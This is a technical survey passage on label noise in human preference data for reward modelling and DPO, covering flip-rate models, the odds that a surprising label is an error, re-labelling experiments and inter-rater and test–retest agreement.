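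Some developers may not care whether ε describes the raters, as long as it improves training. It can act as regularization, which keeps the model from fitting a few labels too closely. This makes sense for cDPO, because its loss on a single label has a minimum at a finite margin (2.2 for ε = 0.10). By contrast, rDPO pushes the model to fit every observed label harder than DPO does. Xu and colleagues tested all three methods on HH_Golden, a dataset in which stronger responses replace the preferred ones. Without inserted flips, the win rates were 88% for cDPO, 87% for DPO and 77% for rDPO. Nearly all of those pairs are obvious, and on obvious pairs an assumed flip rate leaves rDPO's loss without a minimum.

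Smoothing labels by default can also hurt performance. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which replaces yes-or-no labels with graded probabilities, cDPO won 73% of comparisons on a planning task with 10% of the labels flipped, while DPO won 83% and the paper's own method 84%. Gao and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Neither offset the noise, and both sometimes made the results worse. A developer who wants ε only for regularization can choose it by results on held-out comparisons, without knowing an agreement rate.

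## When a surprising label is evidence of an error

A flip rate describes a whole dataset, but a developer repairing the data has to judge individual labels. Usually the only clue is that a label contradicts the reward model. Such a label could be an error, or it could be the less likely outcome of an honest comparison. The flip rate affects which is more probable, but the reward margin matters much more.

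### The odds of a flip

Suppose that A is better than B by a margin Δ and the recorded label favours B. In the flip model, the label is either a flipped choice of A, with probability ε·σ(Δ), or an honest choice of B, with probability (1 − ε)·σ(−Δ). Since σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) equals e^Δ, dividing the first product by the second gives

$$\frac{P(\text{flip}\mid\text{minority label})}{P(\text{no flip}\mid\text{minority label})} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\Delta}$$

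The fraction on the right is the odds of a flip before anyone looks at the label. Each extra unit of margin multiplies those odds by about 2.7. As probabilities:

| Reward margin Δ | Flip rate 1% | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 3% | 13% | 40% |
| 2 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| 3 | 17% | 51% | 83% |
| 4 | 36% | 74% | 93% |
| 6 | 80% | 96% | 99% |

With a flip rate of 5%, a minority label is more likely than not to be a flip once the margin exceeds ln 19, or about 2.94. At that margin, 5% of careful raters choose the worse response, so flips and honest minority labels are equally common. For a flip rate of ε, the threshold is ln((1 − ε)/ε). If none of the labels are flips, the rDPO correction for that rate has no finite solution beyond the same margin.

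When ε is 5%, about 157 of every 1,000 labels on pairs with a margin of 2 go to the worse response. Of these, 44 are flips and 113 are honest, so a developer who reversed all 157 would repair 44 labels and spoil 113. Another 6 flips turn an honest preference for the worse response into a label for the better one, so they don't look wrong. At a margin of 6, only about 52 labels in 1,000 go to the worse response, and 50 of them are flips.

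*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this calculation. It gives each annotator a separate reliability (1 − ε for that person) and computes the probability that each label is right. The model then trains on the recorded label, weighted by that probability, and on the reversed label, weighted by the remainder. *PLC-DPO* uses the model's own margin to sort labels into clean, flipped and tied, but its weights come from a scoring rule and, according to the paper, aren't calibrated probabilities. The rule first subtracts the running average margin, so a label that the model mildly agrees with can count as evidence of a flip just because the model agrees more strongly with most other labels.

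### Why errors on close calls stay hidden

When the margin is zero, seeing the label doesn't change the probability that it was flipped. If you reverse a random 50 of 1,000 labels on exact ties, about half the labels still favour each response, and no calculation on the labels can identify the 50 that changed.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a lower bound on the error rate for detecting flipped labels. They consider a case where half the labels are flipped, and someone who knows the true rewards exactly sees one label per pair and has to decide whether it was flipped. Even the best possible rule is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the reward margin. This equals the ordinary rate of minority labels (27% at a margin of 1).

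When flips are rarer than that, the lowest achievable error is ε or 1/(1 + e^Δ), whichever is smaller. When ε is smaller, the best rule is never to call anything a flip. For example, with a 5% flip rate and a margin under 2.94, even a judge who knows the rewards perfectly should not call any label a flip.

Luo and colleagues also show that finding every flip in a dataset of n comparisons requires all margins to be somewhat larger than ln n. For 100,000 comparisons, ln n is 11.5, a margin at which about one careful rater in 100,000 would choose the worse response. If some fixed share of the pairs has margins below any fixed limit, the chance of a perfect list of flips goes to zero as the dataset grows. Few developers need a perfect list, but the result means that collecting more pairs with one label each would not eventually expose the errors among close calls.

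These hidden errors also bias the scale of the rewards. From obvious pairs, a model can learn which response is better but almost nothing about the size of the margin, because the labels would look the same at a margin of 8 or 12. Luo and colleagues point out that only close calls carry information about the scale. Flipped labels among close calls look like ordinary Bradley–Terry disagreement, so no method, including their own, avoids the bias.

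### When the margin is only an estimate

The formula needs the true margin, but a developer has only a reward model's estimate of it. Suppose the model estimates a margin of 4 for a pair, and the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that this is right and a 10% chance that the pair is an exact tie. With a flip rate of 5%, the probability that a minority label is a flip is 43%, compared with 74% if the margin were known to be 4.

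The drop is this large because the surprising label is also evidence about the margin. Ties produce minority labels half the time, while pairs with a margin of 4 produce them less than 7% of the time, even counting flips. A minority label therefore raises the chance that the pair is a tie from 10% to 46%. If the 10% is instead the chance that the model has the order backwards, with a true margin of −4, the probability of a flip is only 29%. For any kind of uncertainty about the margin, the developer can average σ(Δ) over the plausible margins and use the odds of that average in place of e^Δ. A small chance of a close call then affects the result much more than a small chance of an even wider margin.

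If the reward model was trained on the label being checked, training pulls the estimated margin towards that label and makes an error look less surprising than it should. Scoring each label with a model that wasn't trained on it avoids this problem, but doesn't correct mistakes the model has learned from similar pairs.

### Separating the error rate from the margin

So far, ε was known. Estimating it from preference data is harder, because each pair has two unknowns, ε and the margin, but provides only one measurement, the share of labels that favor A. A share of 73% fits both a margin of 1 with no flips and a margin of 1.32 with 10% flips. Adding raters for the same pair would measure the share more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish between these two explanations. With a single label per pair, even the share is unknown.

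Telling flipped labels from close calls requires labels on other pairs with the same underlying rewards, because a wrong flip rate gives reward margins that don't sum correctly across pairs. Consider five responses, each better than the next by the same amount, where 27% of labels on neighbouring responses favour the worse one. If no labels are flipped, the margin between neighbours is 1, so the first and last responses are 4 apart and 1.8% of labels on that pair should favour the worse one. If 10% of labels are flipped, the margin between neighbours is 1.32, the total is 5.3, and the share should be 10.4%. In 1,000 labels on the first and last responses, that is a difference between 18 and 104 labels for the worse one, which is easy to detect.

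This test assumes that rewards add up along the chain, that the data include some wide margins, and that the flip rate is the same for near and distant pairs. If each pair could have its own flip rate, the 104 labels would fit a 9% flip rate on the outer pair and no flips elsewhere. Most reward-modelling data has no such chains, so the estimate of ε depends on how well the network links pairs with similar text.

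We also have to assume that most labels are right, because replacing ε by 1 − ε and reversing the sign of every reward gives the same probabilities. The likelihood alone therefore can't distinguish a dataset with 5% flips from one in which the raters' true preferences are all reversed and 95% of the labels are flips, even though the second is implausible.

Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each annotator's reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already correct and the annotator's pairs are not all exact ties. The second condition is needed because, on an exact tie, the computed probability that a label is right equals the assumed reliability, so updating leaves the estimate unchanged. The first condition is a stronger assumption, because in practice the model learns its probabilities from the same labels. If it has already fit the flipped labels by narrowing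 its margins, few of them will stand out.

*BayesJudge* (2026), a method for evaluating human and machine judges, contains a parallel result about raters who must choose one option. If 60% of forced choices go to A, that could mean 60% of raters prefer A, or that 40% prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the other 40% see a tie and choose at random. The recorded choices are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show how common ties were.

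When the data support an estimate of the error rate, it can be far below the raw rate of disagreement. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare diagrams of the electron energies in two crystals. They fitted one shared reward and a flip rate to 3,504 labels, and estimated that about 5% of the labels were reversed. Yet 21% of the votes collected with these labels went against a hand-written score for the property the experts were looking for. If the researchers had used that score as the true order, they would have counted about four times as many errors.

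They also checked whether the departures from the score were independent errors. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, and 44 of the 45 pairings of experts disagreed less often than independent errors would predict. Okabe and colleagues rightly add that this count does not by itself establish a shared criterion, because close calls would have the same effect. If two experts each toss a coin on the same 40% of pairs and follow the score on the rest, each departs from the score 20% of the time, and they disagree with each other 20% of the time. Independent errors at that rate would produce 32% disagreement. They therefore rely on the size of the gap between observed and predicted disagreement after allowing for how difficult the comparisons were.

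### Sparse outliers and reliability weights

Some methods for finding individual errors don't assume a single flip rate. They need some other restriction, because a model with a free parameter for every label could fit any dataset.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate shift δ to the margin Δ of each pair, where Δ is the reward of the response labelled as better minus the reward of the other. The probability of the recorded label becomes σ(Δ + δ). A penalty of λ|δ| is meant to keep the shift at zero for most pairs. For a given reward model, the best δ raises the margin to ln(1/λ − 1) if it is below that value and is zero otherwise. This limits the influence of a label that contradicts the reward model, without ever reversing the label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of at most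 λ, whereas under the ordinary loss it can approach 1.

The proof that the method recovers the true rewards requires the number of outliers to grow more slowly than the dataset. If raters mislabel a constant 5% of comparisons, the error bound eventually stops shrinking, however much data there is. This is a demanding restriction, since raters have no reason to become more careful as a dataset grows.

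Luo and colleagues' reliability weights work with a constant share of errors. Each label has a weight w between 0 and 1, and 1 − w acts as that label's flip rate. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the current model contradicts the label by more than a set amount. Past that point, w falls and can reach 0, where the method trains on the reversed label. Luo and colleagues prove that, in a linear reward model, the method finds the flips whose margins are wide enough, provided training starts from a fit that points in roughly the right direction.

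The starting fit relies on most labels being right, but even a minority of errors can spoil it if they follow a pattern. When raters keep reversing the same kind of pair, ordinary DPO learns the pattern as a preference. The reversed labels then agree with the fitted model, so the weights don't pick them out as errors. The proof also assumes that each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed. Luo and colleagues note that estimating a reliability in between would require repeated labels or further assumptions.

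Their experiments show how much depends on the margin. In simulations with flips only on pairs with margins of at least 3.5, the method flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean labels, and 91% of its flags were correct. They then fine-tuned a small language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons after flipping 10–30% of the labels at random. This time it flagged only 30–31% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the other labels, and at most half of the flags were correct. Random flips land on close calls as well as on obvious pairs, and the language model's margins are rough estimates, so a weaker result is what the odds formula would lead one to expect. (The theorems don't cover the settings used for the language model, which lower the weights of suspicious labels without reversing them.)

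### Two experiments that reversed suspicious labels

One way to find out whether suspicious labels are errors is to reverse them and see if training improves. Two well-known attempts led to opposite conclusions.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' margins in favour of the recorded label. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, responding to a question about how to study efficiently, "That's a tough one" was labelled better than a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average margin was −5.86. If that were the true margin, then with a 5% flip rate the probability that this label is an error would be 95%.

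To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs in the same way and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest group of 500, 54.4% in the group nearest zero, and 95.6% in the highest. They also divided the training data into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the lowest two tenths, which they call incorrect data, did worse than chance. Models trained on the next two, which they call ambiguous data, scored about 50%. When they reversed the labels in the lowest 20%, models trained on that data learned the usual order. The published version, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reports that the reversed labels were about as useful as normal data.

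A year later, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, challenged the idea that such pairs are mostly mislabelled. They split a dataset in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and computed its loss on the other half, so that no model scored a label it had trained on. They repeated this with three different splits and ranked the pairs by average loss. When they trained Mistral-7B on the pairs from easiest to hardest, its win rate rose at first, then fell when training reached the hard pairs. It still fell when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%.

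They concluded that label noise was not the main cause, and that the hard pairs were beyond the model's capacity. Larger models could use more of the ranking before performance declined, about 64% of it for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. This supports their conclusion because a wrong label should not become more useful as the model gets larger. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier part of the ranking. With half of UltraFeedback, it raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1%, while reversing labels that a separate reward model disagreed with gave 15.4%. The gain from discarding difficult pairs does not show that their labels are wrong.

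The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Wang and colleagues | Gao, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | HH-RLHF, labelled by crowdworkers | Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small set known for high quality |
| Ranking | Mean margin of ten reward models trained on the same labels | Loss under DPO models that had not seen the pair |
| Share reversed | Lowest 20%, trained on separately | Hardest 40%, at the end of a full training run |
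| Measure | Accuracy on validation labels | Win rate, with a reward model as judge |
| Result | Large improvement | No recovery |

The share of labels reversed may explain much of the disagreement. In HH-RLHF the ensemble contradicted about 25% of the labels, so the lowest 20% contained only labels that it contradicted. The lowest 40% probably also includes many labels that the held-out models agreed with. If those models agreed with 75% of all the labels, for instance, they would agree with 15 of the 40 percentage points reversed, and reversing those labels mostly does damage.

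The examples that Gao, Li and colleagues print fit this explanation. Some of the hardest pairs appear to be mislabeled. In one, the prompt is a request to punctuate a phrase, and the preferred response adds an unrequested travel description while the rejected one only punctuates the phrase. But near the point where the hardest 40% begins, the printed examples are labeled correctly. In one of these, the prompt is to add an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one, and the preferred response has the right sum. Reversing that label teaches the model to get the sum wrong. The failed test therefore shows that the hardest 40% are not mostly errors, but it doesn't show how many of the hardest 5% are.

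### Why reversing labels can help when none is wrong

The positive result of Wang and colleagues is also weaker evidence of errors than it seems. In a dataset of 100 different pairs, all with a margin of 1 and one label each, raters who never make mistakes would favour the better response in about 73 pairs and the worse one in 27. A good ensemble of reward models would learn the right order from the 73 and rank the other 27 labels at the bottom, even though none of them is an error.

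If the experiments were repeated on this dataset, a model trained on the 27 labels alone would learn the reverse order and score far below chance, because every label favours the worse response. A model trained on the reversed labels would learn the right order. A strong judge such as GPT-4 would disagree with most of the original 27. Wang and colleagues took results like these as signs of incorrect labels, but no label here is incorrect. Each label was drawn fairly, and the results arise because someone then collected the draws that went the less likely way.

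Adding a realistic number of errors changes little. With a flip rate of 5%, about 29 labels in 100 are minority labels, and 3 or 4 of those are flips. Reversing all 29 still raises accuracy, even though it corrects only the flips and overwrites about 25 honest answers.

This removes the information about the size of the margin. Once all 100 labels favour the better response, nothing in the data keeps the margins from growing. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order. Suppose the retrained model gives every pair a margin of 4. It orders all of them correctly, but its average loss on fresh labels from the same raters is 1.09, compared with 0.58 for the true margin of 1 and 0.69 for a model that predicts a tie for every pair.

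A better test than accuracy is to compute each model's loss on new, carefully collected labels. If the reversed labels were mistakes, careful raters will mostly choose the better response, and the retrained model will have a lower loss than the original. If they were honest minority judgments, careful raters will keep producing them, and the retrained model will have a higher loss.

In the published version of the Wang study, the ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy on the original validation labels than the models trained with reversed or smoothed labels. It lost this advantage when GPT-4 supplied the labels, and also on the subset where GPT-4 agreed with the human raters. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher peak to fitting noise, but a model can't predict random slips in data it has never seen. Unless the difference is due to chance, the ordinary model had learned a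 systematic pattern in these raters' choices that GPT-4 does not share. That pattern could be a bias worth removing or a legitimate taste, but it isn't inattention. The check on the agreed subset is also biased, because keeping only the labels that GPT-4 confirms removes many honest minority labels along with the errors.

Other results confirm that a correction can help when there are no errors to correct. Bukharin and colleagues tested their method on robot-control tasks with three kinds of simulated rater, one of which follows the Bradley–Terry formula at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Raters of this kind make no labeling errors, and they produce no outliers of the kind that the method models. The paper reports that the method beat ordinary training with every kind of rater. It also beat DPO on two real language datasets, and Bukharin and colleagues infer from this that both very likely contain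 a small percentage of corrupted labels. That doesn't follow, because the method also helped in their simulation when the labels weren't corrupted.

The language-model experiment of Luo and colleagues is more direct evidence for the same point, because they knew which labels they had flipped. When they flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels, the flipped pairs received exactly 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction that *PLC-DPO* applied. Spreading the correction at random would have given the same result, so the method was not finding the errors. The resulting models still won about 54% of comparisons against a model that DPO had trained on the unflipped labels, the same share as with no added flips.

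## Where disagreement between raters concentrates

If most disagreement comes from close calls, raters should agree much more often on pairs with wide margins. This is how often two raters with the same tastes would agree, with and without label errors:

| Reward margin Δ | Agreement, no errors | Agreement, 5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 59% |
| 2 | 79% | 73% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
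| 8 | 99.9% | 90% |

Close calls cause the rise from the top row to the bottom, and the error rate determines the level at which it stops. Several datasets show the rise, but hardly any show that final level.

### Agreement by stated strength and by quality gap

The raters for Meta's Llama 2 models picked the better response and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the reward models were most accurate on held-out pairs rated "significantly better", and that accuracy fell gradually as the stated difference shrank. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this decline, but a reward model may also do worse on subtle pairs because it hasn't learned to detect the difference, even when raters would agree.

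Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts on MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rate between the two chatbots grew. Win rates describe models rather than individual responses, and a weaker chatbot sometimes gives the better answer. The near-100% agreement suggests that the experts rarely clicked the wrong response when the difference was largest, because if they had done so 5% of the time, even a perfect judge would have agreed with them only 95% of the time.

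In *Aya Model* (2024), which introduces a multilingual language model, GPT-4 and human raters compared responses to 200 test prompts and agreed less often when the two models were similar. In English, they agreed 81.5% of the time when Aya's opponent was mT0, which Aya beat in 77.5% of the human comparisons, and 64.0% of the time when it was a variant of Aya. In French, the figures were 82.5% and 58.5%. Part of the drop comes from ties, because people often called the similar models equal while GPT-4 tended to pick a winner. Some of the disagreement on close pairs is therefore about whether to call a tie rather than which response is better.

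Experts can disagree a great deal even after long, careful reading. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank research reports from six AI systems, three reports at a time. Each ranking took 45–50 minutes, and the experts agreed 55.0% of the time. Because they could declare ties, this rate isn't comparable with agreement of around 73% on forced choices. It also doesn't show whether the disagreements fell mostly on reports of similar quality.

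*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read each pair of responses, which provides a sign of indecision separate from the labels. Going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among annotators who disagreed, while re-reading in general was more common among those who agreed. The back-and-forth looks more like a reaction to a close call than a lack of attention.

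The obvious place to test the prediction between human raters is HelpSteer3, which has more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set aside one rater at a time and kept the cases where the others all favoured the same response. They then checked whether the remaining rater favoured it too:

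| Average strength given by the other raters | Votes checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The 100% figures, which cover 3,929 votes on fairly clear pairs, follow automatically from the dataset's filtering, so they don't show that raters made no mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. A rating of −1 is three points away from a rating of 2, so a vote for one response can't survive alongside a "better" or "much better" for the other. The only split that can survive is two votes of "slightly better" for one response against one "slightly better" for the other, so all 118 disagreements in the audit must be of this kind.

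Khorasani and colleagues warn that their 100% figures hold only when the other raters agree. This warning is too weak, because the filter would produce the same figures however often the raters had made mistakes. The filter also inflates the dataset's reported inter-rater agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.890 (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect). Wang, Zeng and colleagues themselves list the filtering among the reasons for the high value.

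### The 2025 re-annotation study

If certain pairs are close calls, they should produce disagreement whenever people judge them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this by having the same people annotate the same data in two formats. The data was 720 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, half concerning helpfulness and half harmlessness, each with two responses. Two of the 33 annotators, who came from a graduate computer science course, judged each item. In one format, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they picked the better response and said whether it was a little or much better, or they picked neither. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation.

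Annotators agreed at similar rates in the two formats, giving the same answer on 59% of items when they compared the responses directly and on 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev derived the preference from the ratings. But the two formats produced disagreement on different items. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. The researchers called an item ambiguous if its two scores were at least three points apart, which was true of 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the preferences. The overlap between the two ambiguous sets was 0.25, where identical sets would score 1. The researchers conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous", and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of annotators.

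The result is a reason not to treat closeness as a fixed property of a pair. It is weaker evidence against the Bradley–Terry account, because the study counted items as ambiguous only when annotators strongly disagreed. Preferences ran from −2 to 2, so a gap of three points means that one annotator found A much better and the other chose B. If two annotators split on a close call, one finding A a little better and the other B, their scores are only two points apart and the item counts as unambiguous. The study found that few items drew strong disagreement in both formats.

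The formats also pick up different kinds of disagreement. Suppose a lenient annotator rates two responses 5 and 4, and a strict one rates them 3 and 2. The annotators differ by two points on each response but agree about which is better.

A correlation of 0.2 is also larger than it looks when only two people judge each item. If half the pairs in a dataset were exact ties and the other half were so obvious that everyone agreed, all the disagreement would come from close calls. But two raters would disagree on only about half the ties, and on a new random half if they judged them again, so the correlation between the two rounds would be just 0.33. This is only a rough guide to the study, which measured disagreement in points, but the study's numbers are consistent with some items being stable close calls. The overlap of 0.25 is also higher than the 0.11 or so expected by chance for unrelated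 sets of those sizes.

The phrase "choice of annotators" also needs careful reading, because the study compared people with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, not one group of people with another. The items on which pairs of models differed strongly barely overlapped with those on which people did (overlap below 0.07). That is a good reason not to use disagreement between small models to find people's close calls, but it isn't evidence that a different group of students would have disagreed on different items.

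Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people agree more when they compare than when they rate. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found more agreement with comparisons. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 with comparisons, and from 0.714 to 0.870 with ratings. Whether comparing increases agreement probably depends on the material being judged.

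### Pairs that trained annotators could not settle

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes close calls found while cleaning public preference data for a series of reward models of the same name, released in July 2025. In some pairs, the user asks something vague and both responses ask for clarification, differing only in wording. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked the data, with access to search engines and language models. The team discarded a pair when an annotator could not tell which response was better. The paper doesn't give a count, so the share of close calls in the original data is unknown.

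It does report how well different annotators reproduced the final human labels. People working without language models matched them on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. If disagreement came almost entirely from taste or from nearly equal responses, one might expect a wider gap than five points. (The discarded pairs are missing from this comparison, and if most of them were subjective, the true gap is wider.)

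Liu and colleagues point out that annotators aren't experts in every kind of mathematics and programming. Someone who can't check a proof may find a correct and an incorrect one equally convincing. Their label is then an honest judgment on a close call, even though a mathematician would find the choice obvious. Language models given similar human-labelled examples matched 93% of the objective labels, which suggests that much of this disagreement comes from missing knowledge.

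Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend treating disagreement as noise where a question has one right answer and as signal where it calls for personal judgment. This is sensible for the objective pairs, as long as nobody equates noise with carelessness. An annotator who can't follow a proof, for example, would not judge it any better by paying closer attention.

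### Measuring the gap without using the labels

Testing whether disagreement concentrates on close calls requires a measure of closeness, and most measures come from the labels themselves. Suppose that 1,000 pairs all have a margin of 1, and three raters judge each pair. By chance alone, they will be unanimous on about 410 pairs and split on 590. Someone who sorts the pairs by disagreement will then report 100% agreement on the "clear" pairs and 33% on the "contested" ones, even though two new raters would agree 61% of the time in either group.

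He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, call this double dipping and examine it in ratings of software documentation and code. Their measure of agreement, Krippendorff's α, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. On code summaries whose three raters all gave different scores for conciseness, α was −0.23. Random guessing would have produced a higher α, so the negative value must come from how the items were chosen. GPT-4-turbo also appeared to judge the content of contested summaries better than human raters did. He and colleagues then replaced the model with a human whose scores had not been used to choose the items, and that human showed the same apparent advantage.

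With six raters per item, they could avoid the problem by using three to sort the items and the other three to measure agreement. The same design would work for preference data, but it needs more raters per pair than HelpSteer3 has.

Filtering is misleading in the same way as sorting, because removing the items with the largest disagreements would raise kappa in any dataset. When Dsouza and Kovatchev did this, the weighted kappa for preferences rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they took the rise to mean that the remaining data were of high quality.

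Stated preference strength is a better measure of how close a comparison is if it comes from someone other than the rater being tested. A rater who misreads the prompt may be quite sure that the wrong response is much better. Strength ratings do contain information about closeness, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants favoured the same response again 73.9% of the time after saying it was "much better", compared with 58.6% after "slightly better".

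Raters can mean very different margins by the same label, such as "much better". HelpSteer3's ratings for general, scientific and coding prompts cluster around "better" in both directions, while those for multilingual prompts, which came from a different vendor's raters, cluster near zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters to be more or less decisive, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. Individual raters vary even more. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another.

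A reward model's margins put all pairs on one scale, but the model learned that scale from labels, often the same ones it is used to check. In the HH-RLHF study that trained ten reward models, every label that the models contradicted was ranked at the bottom. GPT-4's high agreement with the labels in the top group therefore doesn't measure label accuracy on obvious pairs, because the suspicious labels on such pairs were all in the bottom group. Estimating that accuracy would require ranking the pairs by the size of the margin in either direction and counting the contradicted labels among the pairs with the widest margins.

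Measures of the quality gap between responses that don't depend on the labels are rare. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the gap in advance by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. They collected 1,530 comparisons from practising attorneys, who preferred the response intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they combined the comparisons into a ranking for each task, its correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908.

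A third of the individual answers went against the intended order, though most of this averaged out. Experienced attorneys are unlikely to click the wrong response that often, so the more likely causes are close calls or attorneys preferring the supposedly weaker version. The three levels can help distinguish close calls from a constant error rate. If the levels are evenly spaced, each pairing is equally common, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, an overall agreement rate of 66.9% implies about 63% when neighbouring levels are compared and 75% when the highest is compared with the lowest. A constant error rate would give 66.9% for both.

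### Disagreement on obvious pairs

Close calls explain almost none of the disagreement on pairs with wide margins, so an error rate can be calculated from how often raters agree on these pairs. If two raters with the same tastes agree on 95% of them, each rater's error rate is about 2.6%.

In practice this is an upper limit, because some pairs that look obvious are close calls. If one in ten of the seemingly obvious pairs is a tie, two raters who make no mistakes will still disagree on half of those ties, or 5% of the group.

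HelpSteer3 collected the kind of data needed to measure this rate. When two raters mark A as much better and a third marks B as much better, the third may well have slipped or misread something. But the filter removes these cases by dropping either the outlying vote or the whole pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain that a large spread suggests an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important. These two causes affect a reward model very differently, and a count of the removed votes by strength would have helped to tell them apart.

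The other datasets don't provide the rate either. The near-100% agreement on MT-Bench suggests that its experts seldom slipped, but the gap there is between chatbots' win rates, which come from judges' votes. Brocai and Becker's school texts have an independent scale, based on teachers' comparisons, but the judges they tested were language models. *JudgmentBench* has human judges and a gap that doesn't depend on their answers, but two thirds of the judges' answers follow the intended order, so most of its pairs are probably too close to expose slips.

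A developer could measure raters' error rate directly by mixing in pairs with a clear answer, such as a relevant response against one written for a different prompt. If raters get 5% of these wrong, 400 answers would be enough to estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. The estimate would be too low if raters recognized the test pairs and judged them more carefully.

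## What repeated judgments by the same rater show

A developer can also look for errors without using pairs that have known answers, by showing a rater the same pair some time later and checking whether the label changes. A change can't come from differences in taste between people, because only one person is involved. Either the pair was a close call and the rater chose differently the second time, the rater made a mistake on one of the two occasions, or the rater changed their mind in between.

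### What a repeat can separate

The 27% of minority labels at a margin of 1 could come from raters who all toss the same biased coin, or from 27% of raters who would choose B every time. One label from each rater can't distinguish these cases, but a second label can:

| Source of the 27% minority labels | Two raters agree | One rater gives the same label twice | One rater, on obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
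| Close call (margin of 1) | 61% | 61% | Near 100% |
| Label errors (flip rate of 27%) | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Fixed tastes (27% always choose B) | 61% | 100% | 100% |

A realistic flip rate would be much lower than 27%. At 5%, a rater would give the same label twice on 90.5% of obvious pairs.

Most data will contain a mixture of all three sources. Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i chooses A on a given pair. That rater's two labels match with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², and averaging over raters gives

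$$\text{test–retest agreement} - \text{inter-rater agreement} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The gap between test–retest agreement and agreement between raters therefore measures how much raters differ from one another. The gap between test–retest agreement and 100% measures close calls and errors together, which can be separated only by using pairs in which one option is obviously better.

The calculation assumes that the two labels are independent, but they may not be. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it. One who misreads a prompt the same way both times makes an error that the repeat can't reveal. A rater who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent if the responses keep their positions and perfectly inconsistent if they swap.

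Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using duplicated pairs to monitor paid annotators. In their model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise picks at random, so 1 − η is a lapse rate. Even a careful label has a probability δ/2 of differing from the annotator's other label on the pair. The expected agreement is then

$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

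An annotator who guesses on 20% of pairs and is otherwise perfectly stable reaches 90% agreement. An annotator who is always careful but has a δ of 0.2 reaches the same rate, so a developer can use the agreement rate to measure carelessness only if they already know δ.

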